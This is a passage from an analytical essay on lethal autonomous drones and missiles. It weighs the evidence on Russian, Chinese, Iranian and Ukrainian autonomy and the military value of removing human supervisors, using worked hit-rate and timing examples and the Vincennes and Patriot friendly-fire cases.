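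The evidence on upgraded Shaheds is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports a Ukrainian official's claim that the MS001 version identifies targets by itself. Ukraine's database of captured parts includes Jetson kits from a Shahed-136, but CSIS warns that such parts do not by themselves confirm autonomy. Adding radio links to these drones may even increase human control, since nobody guides a basic Shahed. A Ukrainian colonel told Janes that Russia's mass attacks include loitering munitions with radios that form a mesh network for command and control, in which each drone can relay signals for others. The colonel also said that these attacks are not swarms, although journalists often use the word for any large number of drones.

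### China

American officials usually name China alongside Russia, but the public evidence about the two countries is not comparable. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so investigators have had no recent battlefields where they could collect its drones. The public evidence on China consists of doctrine, demonstrations and sales material.

In 2020 Nand Mulchandani, then acting head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that China and Russia were exporting autonomous combat systems "without providing any evidence of adequate technical or ethical safeguards". The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?* reports the remark and speculates that such drones could "perhaps" operate with complete autonomy. But the lack of evidence could reflect secrecy rather than a lack of safeguards. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said more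 specifically in 2019 that Chinese firms were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Given the Kronshtadt case, an advertisement alone is not enough evidence that a drone can do this.

Chinese military writers take machine-speed war seriously. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the armed forces have organised much of their long-term planning around AI. Some Chinese officers have speculated that combat could become too fast for human minds to follow. Such writing is a reason to expect that China will want weapons that can fight unsupervised. But it is weak evidence that China already has them, because American officers have written much the same about the speed of future war, and few readers conclude that the United States has stopped supervising its weapons.

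Demonstrations of drone swarms are no more conclusive. Sheehan mentions 1,000 synchronised Chinese drones as an achievement in swarming, but drones can fly in formation by following precomputed paths, without being able to find a target or decide whether to attack it. A demonstration in which drones searched unfamiliar ground for vehicles and divided the vehicles among themselves would be more relevant, but it would not show whether China intended to let them strike without permission.

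The Chinese Communist Party also has reasons to keep people in charge. The armed forces answer to the party rather than to the state, political commissars share authority with commanders, and the leadership has repeatedly purged senior officers since 2023. Leaders this anxious about loyalty may not want a junior officer to release a weapon that nobody can recall, particularly near Taiwan, where one mistaken attack could start a war with the United States. Work's claim that such machines keep power in a few hands could be true of a system that the top leadership controls directly, but it fits much less well with thousands of cheap drones controlled by brigades.

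China and Russia also differ in what they say to other governments. CSIS notes that China has repeatedly emphasised international limits on fully autonomous weapons, though it defines such weapons very narrowly, while Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions. A planner therefore needs to estimate *p*, the chance in the earlier game that a rival will keep supervision, separately for each rival. Russian wreckage is a fairly good reason to lower *p* for Russia, but it is little evidence about China, which matters more to most American arguments for loosening supervision.

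### Iran and armed groups

Iran's main contribution so far is a cheap airframe. It supplied Russia with Shahed-131 and Shahed-136 drones and the knowledge to build them. Russian engineers have added better navigation, protection from jamming and, in some cases, computer vision, though CSIS says the extent of Iran's involvement in those upgrades is unclear. The two countries signed a memorandum on AI in 2025. According to reports in 2026, Iran has used Russian-made Geran-2 drones, a version of the Shahed-136, against the United Arab Emirates. If the drones that went to Iran had targeting computers, Iran would have gained autonomous technology directly from Russia, but nobody seems to have shown that they had them.

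A less discussed Iranian weapon, the 358 missile, may be closer to autonomous. American officials who examined missiles from intercepted shipments to Yemen said it flies to an area, circles and uses its own sensors to find aircraft. If the description is right, Iran has made a weapon that selects its own targets and has tried to supply it to the Houthi movement. There is less to confuse with a target in the sky than on a street, but the missile might still mistake an airliner or a rescue helicopter for one.

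Most armed groups are known to have used only drones with human pilots. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) counts only 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, but 107 the next year and 233 the year after that. In 2023 the cartels carried out 260 by the end of June. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated whether people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, although the growth in attacks began earlier. The paper concludes that what has spread so far is human skill, "not AI knowledge".

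Armed groups usually have less practical reason to automate than Russia and Ukraine, which do so largely because jamming breaks their radio links and each side hunts the other's pilots. A cartel attacking a village police post usually has neither problem, so it gains little by giving up a pilot who can see what he is doing. That could change once police and armies buy more jammers. A group that doesn't care whom it kills could also accept software with an error rate that would worry most armies. For now, though, the claim that armed groups field weapons with less human control is mainly a forecast.

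### How the technology spreads

A group that wants an autonomous weapon can buy a complete one, and the Libyan case shows that an embargo may not prevent this. It can also build one from ordinary parts, such as a Jetson computer, which costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told Kramer that it sells these computers to students, developers and startups in many countries but not in Russia, and that resellers make them widely available. They also power drones from Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio, according to Calibre Defence. An outright ban on them would therefore harm civilian robotics and friendly armies. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) treats the Zaporizhzhia drone as a sign of how hard it is to keep such technology from adversaries.

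Reports that seem to conflict about where the parts come from can both be true, because a drone's motor and body may be Chinese while the chip that recognises the target is American. UNITED24 Media describes the V2U as mostly Chinese, and its motor, satellite-navigation module, rangefinder and storage drive are from China. CSIS looked only at the parts that matter for AI, selecting 705 processors, memory units and sensors from the Ukrainian database of captured components. Companies headquartered in the United States had made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors, while Chinese companies had made less than 9% of the total.

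China matters more as a route for these chips than as a maker of them. After the 2022 sanctions, direct exports from Western countries to Russia fell sharply and shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. CSIS calls China the main channel by which such components still reach Russia. India was Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology in 2024, and its shipments included servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. China's leaders could probably slow Russia's progress on autonomous weapons by policing this trade, but Russia would need only a tiny share of the chips sold in a huge consumer market to equip a few thousand drones.

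Vision software spreads even more easily. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely downloadable family of programs for finding objects in images. As downloaded, it recognises everyday things such as cars and people. Engineers can train it to find propane tanks or a particular air-defence launcher by showing it many labelled pictures of them. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality, which suggests that an army can generate at least some of the pictures by computer. Realistic combat images are harder to get and may be the scarcest resource for this training. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, appears to use related software in its civilian drones for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires, so it can improve its image recognition outside combat.

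A country can develop weapons more easily by copying ones it captures. Iran built drones modelled on an American RQ-170 that it captured in 2011. An autonomous drone that fails to explode can reveal more than a remotely piloted one, because its software has to be on board, whereas a remote operator's skill can't be recovered with the drone. Ukrainian experts who were able to read the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia could in principle have copied what they found. Encryption makes copying harder but takes the drone's builder some effort.

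### Ukraine's own automation

Ukraine, a democracy and a partner of the states that worry about adversaries, may have been the first to use an unsupervised weapon. If it was, that would be some evidence against the view that authoritarian government is what pushes states towards such weapons.

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 test of ten quadcopters. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, they flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which they searched for targets themselves. Small Wars Journal places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and says the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine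 used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

His account has the same weaknesses as the Russian cases and a few more. He sells drones, and he was speaking at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. The government has not confirmed the test. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the company has not repeated the trial and that the drones sent back no video, so nobody watched them choose a victim. Still, someone in Ukraine's drone industry had less reason to invent this than an enemy would have had. If he is telling the truth, Ukraine used drones that selected their own targets to kill people more than a year before investigators found a V2U without a modem.

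Ukraine's official policy is hard to reconcile with its tests of autonomous weapons. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Yet both the Ukrainian and Russian armies widely use terminal guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, told the New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

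Ukraine's plans for 2026 point towards more autonomy. In March the government let Ukrainian and foreign companies train AI models on combat images through a defence ministry platform, without giving them access to the sensitive databases. Fedorov called autonomous systems the future of war and said the task was to make drones more autonomous so that they find targets faster and "help make decisions", according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. The prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, described the battlefield data as unique in the world, in the government newspaper's *Розвиток безпілотних систем на основі ШІ*. The platform may also remove one of the main obstacles for Ukraine's partners, who have the computers and engineers but lack combat images.

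In September, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government organisation for defence technology, tested systems that automatically guide drones onto moving ground vehicles. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase, according to the Ukrainian news article *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026). The headline translates as "Drones with AI find and destroy targets themselves", but the article's summary describes terminal-guidance modules. If a Russian ministry had announced the same test under the same headline, some Western readers would probably have taken it as proof that its drones kill without human supervision.

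Claims about Ukrainian swarms need similar care. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report on Swarmer, whose software lets drones decide the order of their attacks and adapt when one has a low battery. The article mentions the possibility of launching thousands of drones at once, but the night operation it describes used three. Letting drones decide which one goes first also delegates much less to them than letting them decide what to destroy.

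The experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* don't expect operators to disappear soon. One said that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He preferred that an operator guide the drone to the right area before it searches, but he also allowed for it to find and identify its target after losing contact. Nobody could then stop it during the part of the flight when a mistake is most likely to kill someone. In Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора*, an interviewee praises software that marks a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not even see it. An operator who approves that mark is formally supervising the weapon but adds little judgment of his own.

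Ukraine's progress is evidence against Work's explanation for unsupervised weapons, though not against his prediction about Russia. Russia and Ukraine have very different governments, but both are moving toward less human control because they face the same jamming, danger to pilots and shortage of soldiers. This strengthens the general forecast, since any army in a similar war might do the same. It also makes it harder to present dropping supervision as something only an unscrupulous adversary would do. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, frames Ukraine's choice as one between survival, autonomy and ethics, which is close to the argument American officials make about their own country's choice.

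### How the United States looks to its rivals

In a 2019 white paper, China accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged countries, especially major powers, not to seek that kind of advantage, apparently with the United States in mind.

A Chinese or Russian planner could make a respectable case against the United States from public American records. The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, and the department won't discuss its reviews of particular weapons. Mulchandani's complaint about missing evidence of safeguards could therefore apply to his own department, at least for individual weapons.

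The comparison has limits, because the United States publishes its rules and nobody has produced wreckage of an American weapon like the modem-less V2U. On the public evidence, Russia has gone further in use. But a Chinese planner who doubts American promises has to judge from speeches, budgets, demonstrations and the silence around secret programmes, just as American planners do with China. If each side assumes the worst about what the other keeps secret, both will set *p* lower than what they have seen justifies.

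## How much military advantage comes from removing the supervisor

Russia's drones without radio links put other armies at a disadvantage only if those drones fight better than supervised ones. Advocates expect autonomy to keep weapons working when the enemy jams their links, make them react faster, and let one operator use more of them at once. But software can deliver much of each gain while a person still chooses the target or can stop the attack. The argument about adversaries therefore depends on how much advantage remains after a state has automated everything it can under supervision.

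### Jamming and hit rates

Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

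Bondar calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but her ranges for success rates, 10–20% without the software and 70–80% with it, imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The improvement would be smaller for highly skilled pilots, at 1.4 to 2.7 times, because they typically succeed 30–50% of the time without the software. Kirichenko (2025), in an article for the US Army War College, uses this higher baseline and puts the success rate with AI at about 80%.

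These figures come from interviews, not a trial that compared similar crews attacking similar targets. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told Bondar that the numbers were right, but some of those companies sell the software. One of them, The Fourth Law, makes a vision module that costs about $70. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with the company's modules, but also gives a range of two to five times for the improvement in mission success. According to RBC-Ukraine, which summarised an article in Le Monde, the first ten test launches all hit their targets, but a system with a true hit rate of 74% would do the same in about one of every twenty ten-launch tests.

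Reports also conflict about moving targets. Manufacturers told Bondar that VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, can hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h. A few months later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that Ukrainian AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Perhaps the software follows a truck well on a clear test range but loses it among trees or in dust.

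The larger problem is that these numbers measure the effect of terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces call "last-mile navigation", not of letting a machine choose the target. A pilot using VGI-9 finds the vehicle, locks on and hands over control, and can make small corrections while the link lasts. If the link fails, nobody can call off the drone, but a person has still chosen the target.

This arrangement works because many jammers have a short reach. Portable Russian equipment protects a radius of about 200–300 metres around a valuable object, while The Fourth Law's system can take control 400–500 metres from the target. The operator can therefore confirm the target before the drone enters the jammed area. If the jamming starts earlier in the flight, VGI-9 can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot regains control. But larger jammers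 cover much wider areas, and the operator may lose the picture before any target comes into view.

Figures in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) help check the claimed gains. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept count of its sorties. The drone hit its target in 43% of them, and enemy jamming brought it down in 31%. The hit rate among the 69% that were not jammed was therefore about 62% (43/69). If software had saved every jammed drone, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, the team's overall hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%, which is less than a 1.5-fold improvement.

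A fourfold gain would require the software to solve other problems as well, and it may. FPV drones often lose their signal behind buildings and hills as they descend, and even experienced pilots fly into trees and power lines. Jajcay's team also turned down some missions because of expected interference, bad weather or technical faults, and better software would have made some of these possible. The team's success rate was only 20–30% when the missions it turned down are included.

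A higher hit rate does not always bring a comparable military gain. The team flew most of its sorties against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck. Each sortie used about $500 of equipment, while a mortar shell costs less than $100.

The technology has spread since Jajcay left. Trench Art, a newsletter, argued in 2026 that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem he described. It dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range "middle strike" drones. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, reported in May 2026 that machine vision guides drones over the last several hundred metres. Most of the published success rates, however, date from 2025.

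Some crews already leave more of the choice to the software. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. According to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, he can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away, and the system homes in once its camera detects the target. If several vehicles are near that waypoint, the software may in effect choose which one to hit.

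### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the radio link survives until impact in 30% of attacks, and when it does, a drone under an operator's control hits 60% of the time. If that drone aborts whenever it loses the link, it hits in 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of attacks. A drone that always acts alone and hits in 50% of attacks does so about 2.8 times as often. But if the link always holds, the supervised drone does better, hitting 60% of the time rather than 50%. The two hit equally often when the link survives in 0.50/0.60, or about 83%, of attacks.

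Armies also have two intermediate designs. In one, the operator controls the drone while the link holds, and the drone searches for a target alone if the link fails. In the other, as with VGI-9, the operator chooses the target and software flies the final approach. Suppose that in 75% of attacks the operator has time to choose before the link fails, the software then hits as often as the operator would, and the drone aborts if nobody has chosen a target. Suppose also that an attack strikes the wrong object 2% of the time when a person chooses the target and 10% of the time when the drone does.

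| Design | Correct hits when the link often fails | Wrong objects hit when the link often fails | Correct hits when the link always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborts if the link fails | 18% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Always acts alone | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Obeys the operator, then searches alone | 53% | 7.6% | 60% |
| Operator chooses, software finishes | 45% | 1.5% | 60% |

Let *c* be the harm of hitting one wrong object, measured in correct hits. Always acting alone is then worth 0.50 − 0.10*c* per attempt, and aborting is worth 0.18 − 0.006*c*. Acting alone is better only if *c* is below 0.32/0.094, or about 3.4. If one wrong strike does as much harm as ten correct ones do good, acting alone is worth −0.50 per attempt, a net harm, while aborting is worth 0.12.

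With these numbers, a drone that obeys its operator until the link fails is always better than one that ignores the operator while the link works, because it hits more correct targets and fewer wrong ones. The remaining choice is what the drone should do after the link fails. Searching alone yields 8 more correct hits per 100 attempts than having the operator choose beforehand, but also about 6 more wrong hits, so it is better only if *c* is below 0.08/0.061, or about 1.3.

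The case for letting a drone search on its own gets stronger as jamming spreads. If the operator could choose a target in only 30% of attacks, the drone that relies on his choice would succeed 18% of the time, no more than the one that aborts. The example also leaves out the risk that using a radio will reveal where the operator is.

### Fibre-optic control

An operator can stay in contact with a drone through an optical fibre instead of a radio link. The drone unwinds the fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Jammers cannot interrupt this connection, and the enemy has no radio transmissions to detect. Russia began using first-person-view (FPV) drones of this kind in spring 2024, and Ukraine soon followed.

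Altman (2025), in *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*, interviewed a drone commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade with the call sign Yas. Yas estimated that a working fibre-optic drone has about a 50% chance of striking its target, and that a radio drone's chance of reaching its target can fall to 30%. These are one officer's estimates, and they measure different outcomes. They do not establish whether fibre works better or worse than the AI guidance in Bondar's study, because different units may count success differently.

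Fibre-optic drones have had a large effect on some battles. According to the Atlantic Council, Russian drones of this type contributed to Ukraine losing 25% more vehicles than Russia in the Kursk campaign. A Ukrainian medic said the drones watched every route and that logistics "just collapsed". A person controlled these drones during the attack, so Russia gained this advantage without giving up supervision.

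The cable can snag or tear, and the drone cannot easily circle or double back without tangling it. The drone can, however, land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. In May 2025 Yas was paying about $1,200 for a drone with a ten-kilometre range. His unit had used the drones effectively at up to 15 kilometres, and he said the enemy already had a 30-kilometre version. Good Ukrainian manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months, and less than 5% of his drones used fibre. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of drones using fibre at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia in April 2026, but the origin of those figures is unclear.

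An army may still need AI guidance if it is short of fibre-optic cable or attacking beyond the cable's reach. Fibre also does little for an army short of pilots, because someone has to fly each drone. Within the cable's range, though, fibre weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to choose between losing a drone and letting it act alone.

### Faster reactions

A human on the loop does not delay a weapon's first shot, so the argument from speed is mainly an argument against requiring approval for each target.

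Much of the delay in a drone strike has nothing to do with approval. Bondar reports that FPV signals can lag by two to three seconds. A truck driving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot steers towards a place it has already left. Onboard guidance removes this lag once the pilot has chosen the truck. In good conditions, Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from receiving a request to hitting the target. If approval had taken ten seconds of that, removing it would have saved about 1% of the time. The team sometimes waited up to half an hour for a free radio frequency.

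Speed matters more when one machine fights another. The Fourth Law wants to build sentry drones that wait in front of a trench, spot an incoming FPV drone and take off by themselves to ram it or explode nearby. If a soldier had to approve each launch, he might well do so too late. But he could switch the sentries on when an attack began and order them to hold when friendly drones were due, which would keep him on the loop.

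Sheehan calls reaction at "machine speed" a strategic advantage in general terms, but does not measure what it has gained in battle. There is far less evidence that speed gives a decisive advantage than that guidance helps under jamming. Removing the supervisor probably gains little in attacks on vehicles and positions.

### More weapons per operator

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS counts three to six people needed to hit a target with one FPV drone, including a pilot, someone watching sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Only the commander's decision is supervision in the sense meant here.

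Suppose a unit attacks with ten drones and needs 13 people: one pilot per drone, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. If software flies the drones and the commander still approves every target, the attack needs three people. Letting the drones choose their own targets saves at most one more person, and someone still has to order the attack.

Approval can become a bottleneck when many drones find targets at once. If the commander takes ten seconds over each, the tenth drone waits 100 seconds, and its target may have moved by then. With a human on the loop, the drones would not have to wait for approval. Removing the supervisor adds a large further advantage only when there are far more drones than any person could watch.

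In her 2025 study for CSIS, Bondar found that Ukraine was still testing swarms on a small scale. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled all of the machines remotely. The Decoder later reported a similar success in *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, only 10,000 were AI-enhanced, so almost all of them were piloted.

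Making drones easier to fly may bring a quicker gain than removing the supervisor. Jajcay says the basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots lasts about five weeks and that its graduates still need practice. Bondar says soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. An army with more people able to fly drones can launch more of them without removing anyone who chooses targets or supervises targeting. A March 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, discusses one operator using many platforms, which is a different aim from having no operator.

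### Decoys, friendly fire and shared mistakes

An unsupervised weapon can also waste its attack on a decoy. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. Bondar says in one place that AI can help counter decoys that fool the human eye, and in another that decoys confuse both algorithms and operators. Whether the software recognizes a decoy probably depends on whether its training included that kind.

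Suppose a field contains one missile launcher and three decoys, and a drone's software cannot tell them apart. A drone that hits whatever it selects will destroy the launcher only a quarter of the time, although a count of hits would show a success every time. An operator who saw the launcher fire ten minutes earlier could do much better, but an operator with only the drone's camera picture might not.

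Friendly vehicles create a similar difficulty. The Ukrainian targeting kit ZIR can recognise infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, tanks and other targets, but recognising a truck does not establish which side it belongs to. An army can confine the drone to an area where it has no troops of its own, but this works only if its map is current and the drone does not stray.

A drone that resists jamming is harder to stop when it attacks its own side by mistake. Jajcay describes Ukrainian infantry who switched on their portable jammers when they heard any drone, without waiting to learn whose it was. His team lost some of its own drones this way, but the jammers also gave soldiers a crude defence against a friendly drone attacking them by mistake. That defence would not work if the drone no longer needed a link to its operator.

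A mistake can also repeat across a whole fleet. Suppose 100 drones each have a 5% chance of attacking the wrong object. If the errors are independent, five drones will attack the wrong object on average, and ten or more will do so only about 3% of the time. If all 100 share one model, and a certain camouflage pattern or kind of light triggers the same error in each, the average may still be five, but there is now a 5% chance that all 100 make the error together.

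An enemy will look for such a pattern and use it again. Bondar reports that developers have to keep retraining target-recognition models as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian system that detects aircraft by sound, need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type. A fleet of attack drones could make the same mistake many times in a week. If the drones send nothing back, their commanders may not realise why the attacks are failing. A supervisor who sees one drone dive on an inflatable tank can warn the other crews.

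Human pilots also repeat each other's mistakes, particularly when they rely on the same false intelligence. Ukraine has some protection against shared mistakes because many companies train small, specialised models instead of a single model for all drones. That protection is weaker if the companies all start from the same free software, or if the army standardises on one product to make buying and repairs easier.

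Armies therefore have a military reason, apart from the law, to distrust unsupervised weapons. A general who cannot predict when 100 drones will make the same mistake has to keep other forces ready in case they do. Kempkey and colleagues similarly argue that wartime pressure to deploy less safe advanced AI depends on how much safeguards reduce its speed and capability, and on how much militaries want reliable and predictable weapons.

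### The advantage in four kinds of mission

In missile defence, having a human on the loop, who can stop a shot, instead of in the loop, who must approve it, can be decisive. If an acoustic Zvook sensor beside a power station first detects an attack drone 4.8 kilometres away flying at 180 km/h, the drone arrives 96 seconds later. The warning takes about 12 seconds to reach Ukraine's command software, which leaves 84 seconds for someone to approve a shot. A cruise missile detected at 6.9 kilometres and flying at 900 km/h leaves only about 16 seconds after the same delay. Automatic firing is much more useful against the missile, but removing the person who can order the system to hold fire adds almost no further advantage and leaves nobody to protect a stray friendly aircraft.

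Removing the supervisor is most likely to help in front-line strikes, where jamming is heavy, targets move, and civilians have left some sectors. If wide-area jamming keeps operators from seeing targets in time, a drone that searches a small area on its own could find some that no supervised drone would reach. But this is an advantage over a supervised drone that has neither a cable nor guidance software. The extra gain could be small compared with a drone that guides itself to a target its operator chose shortly before the link failed, and a few attacks on friendly troops could cancel that gain.

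For strikes far behind the front, the main bottleneck is getting through air defenses. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, RUSI researchers found that attacks on heavily defended targets often require more than 100 drones along a single route. If 100 drones set out and 10 arrive, raising their accuracy from 60% to 80% adds two hits, while getting 20 through at 60% accuracy adds six. Better routes, decoys and more drones may therefore be worth more than removing a supervisor.

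Many deep targets also stay in the same place. The Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, follows a mission plan that analysts write in advance and that one operator said runs to 15–20 pages. Its final approach was still mainly manual when Bondar wrote. A drone sent to a refinery does not need to select a target. Autonomous target selection could add more against mobile launchers or trains beyond radio range, which a military may otherwise be unable to attack.

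Any advantage from autonomy may also fade as the enemy adapts. Militarnyi, citing Ukrainian armed forces data, reports that the success rate of GMLRS guided rockets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. Drones that choose their own targets could also become less effective once the enemy learns which shapes they target.

Buildings block radio signals, so drones are likely to lose their links in populated areas, where a mistake can do the most harm. Sheehan warns that the commercial-grade imaging on Russia's V2U could misidentify people where civilians and fighters look alike. Yas's unit instead dealt with lost signals by landing a relay drone on the roof of a building and flying an attack drone inside, with a picture he called "just perfect".

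That picture protects civilians only if the operator and his commanders want to spare them. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV pilots have hit obviously civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and that a UN inquiry found that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. An army that attacks civilians on purpose loses little by removing such operators, but an army trying to avoid them would give up its best chance of noticing a mistake. In return it would get a few extra hits, which a relay or a cable might have provided anyway.

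## Whether a supervisor can intervene in time, and the case for setting limits before launch

Noticing a mistake helps little if the attack is over before the operator can act. The time he has depends on how far away the sensors detect a target, how fast it approaches, and how long the weapon system takes to respond.

### Seconds to decide

Suppose a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 25 kilometres away (all figures here are illustrative). At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 83 seconds. The ship's software takes 10 seconds to track and classify it, and an interceptor takes another 25 to reach it, which leaves 48 seconds for a person to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, one operator judging them in turn has less than 5 seconds for each.

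| Missile speed | Time until arrival | Time left to judge one missile | Time left for each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 83 s | 48 s | 4.8 s |
| 600 m/s | 42 s | 7 s | 0.7 s |
| 900 m/s | 28 s | None | None |

The 900 m/s missile would hit the ship before the interceptor could reach it, even without a supervisor to approve the shot. The ship would need a faster interceptor or earlier warning. The radar would have to detect the missile about 75 kilometres away to give the crew 48 seconds.

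Automatic fire changes the outcome in a narrower set of cases. If a person needs 5 seconds to judge a missile, waiting for approval is fatal against a single missile only at speeds between about 625 and 714 m/s. Against ten at once, it becomes fatal at about 294 m/s. In this example, the number of missiles overwhelms the operator sooner than their speed does. A crew can reduce the delay by judging the missiles as a group, since ten objects flying low in formation from an enemy coast are unlikely to include an airliner.

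These figures apply when a person must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the system may fire as soon as it has classified the missile, which leaves the supervisor only the interceptor's 25-second flight to abort the shot. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system can abort a missile in flight (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Without an abort command, the supervisor would have no time to intervene. If the system holds fire until the last safe moment, the supervisor also gets the 48 seconds, but the ship loses the chance of a second shot if the first one misses.

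An attacker can usually design a weapon to give its supervisor time to intervene, as long as the radio link holds. A loitering munition that has found a truck can circle for ten seconds before it dives, while its software tracks the truck. Waiting is riskier if the target is about to fire or reach cover. But time is short mainly in defence, where the Pentagon already exempts many supervised weapons from senior review.

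### Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment. They cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Humans were in the loop and made the decision to fire, but if their account is right, a weapon that relied on the system's identification might have spared the airliner.

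In the Patriot failures of 2003, by contrast, crews trusted a machine that was wrong. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode that needs an operator's approval to fire and an automatic mode that fires unless an operator halts it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18.

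The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the soldiers who fired at the Tornado acted on the computer's recommendation and thought they were defending their own outpost. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of these (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%, but even 2% would worry pilots who had to fly past a Patriot battery every day.

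The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to restore human control. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

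An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In 1992 he had written an unpublished paper warning about the automatic mode. The Army nevertheless went on to use less experienced Patriot crews and train them less.

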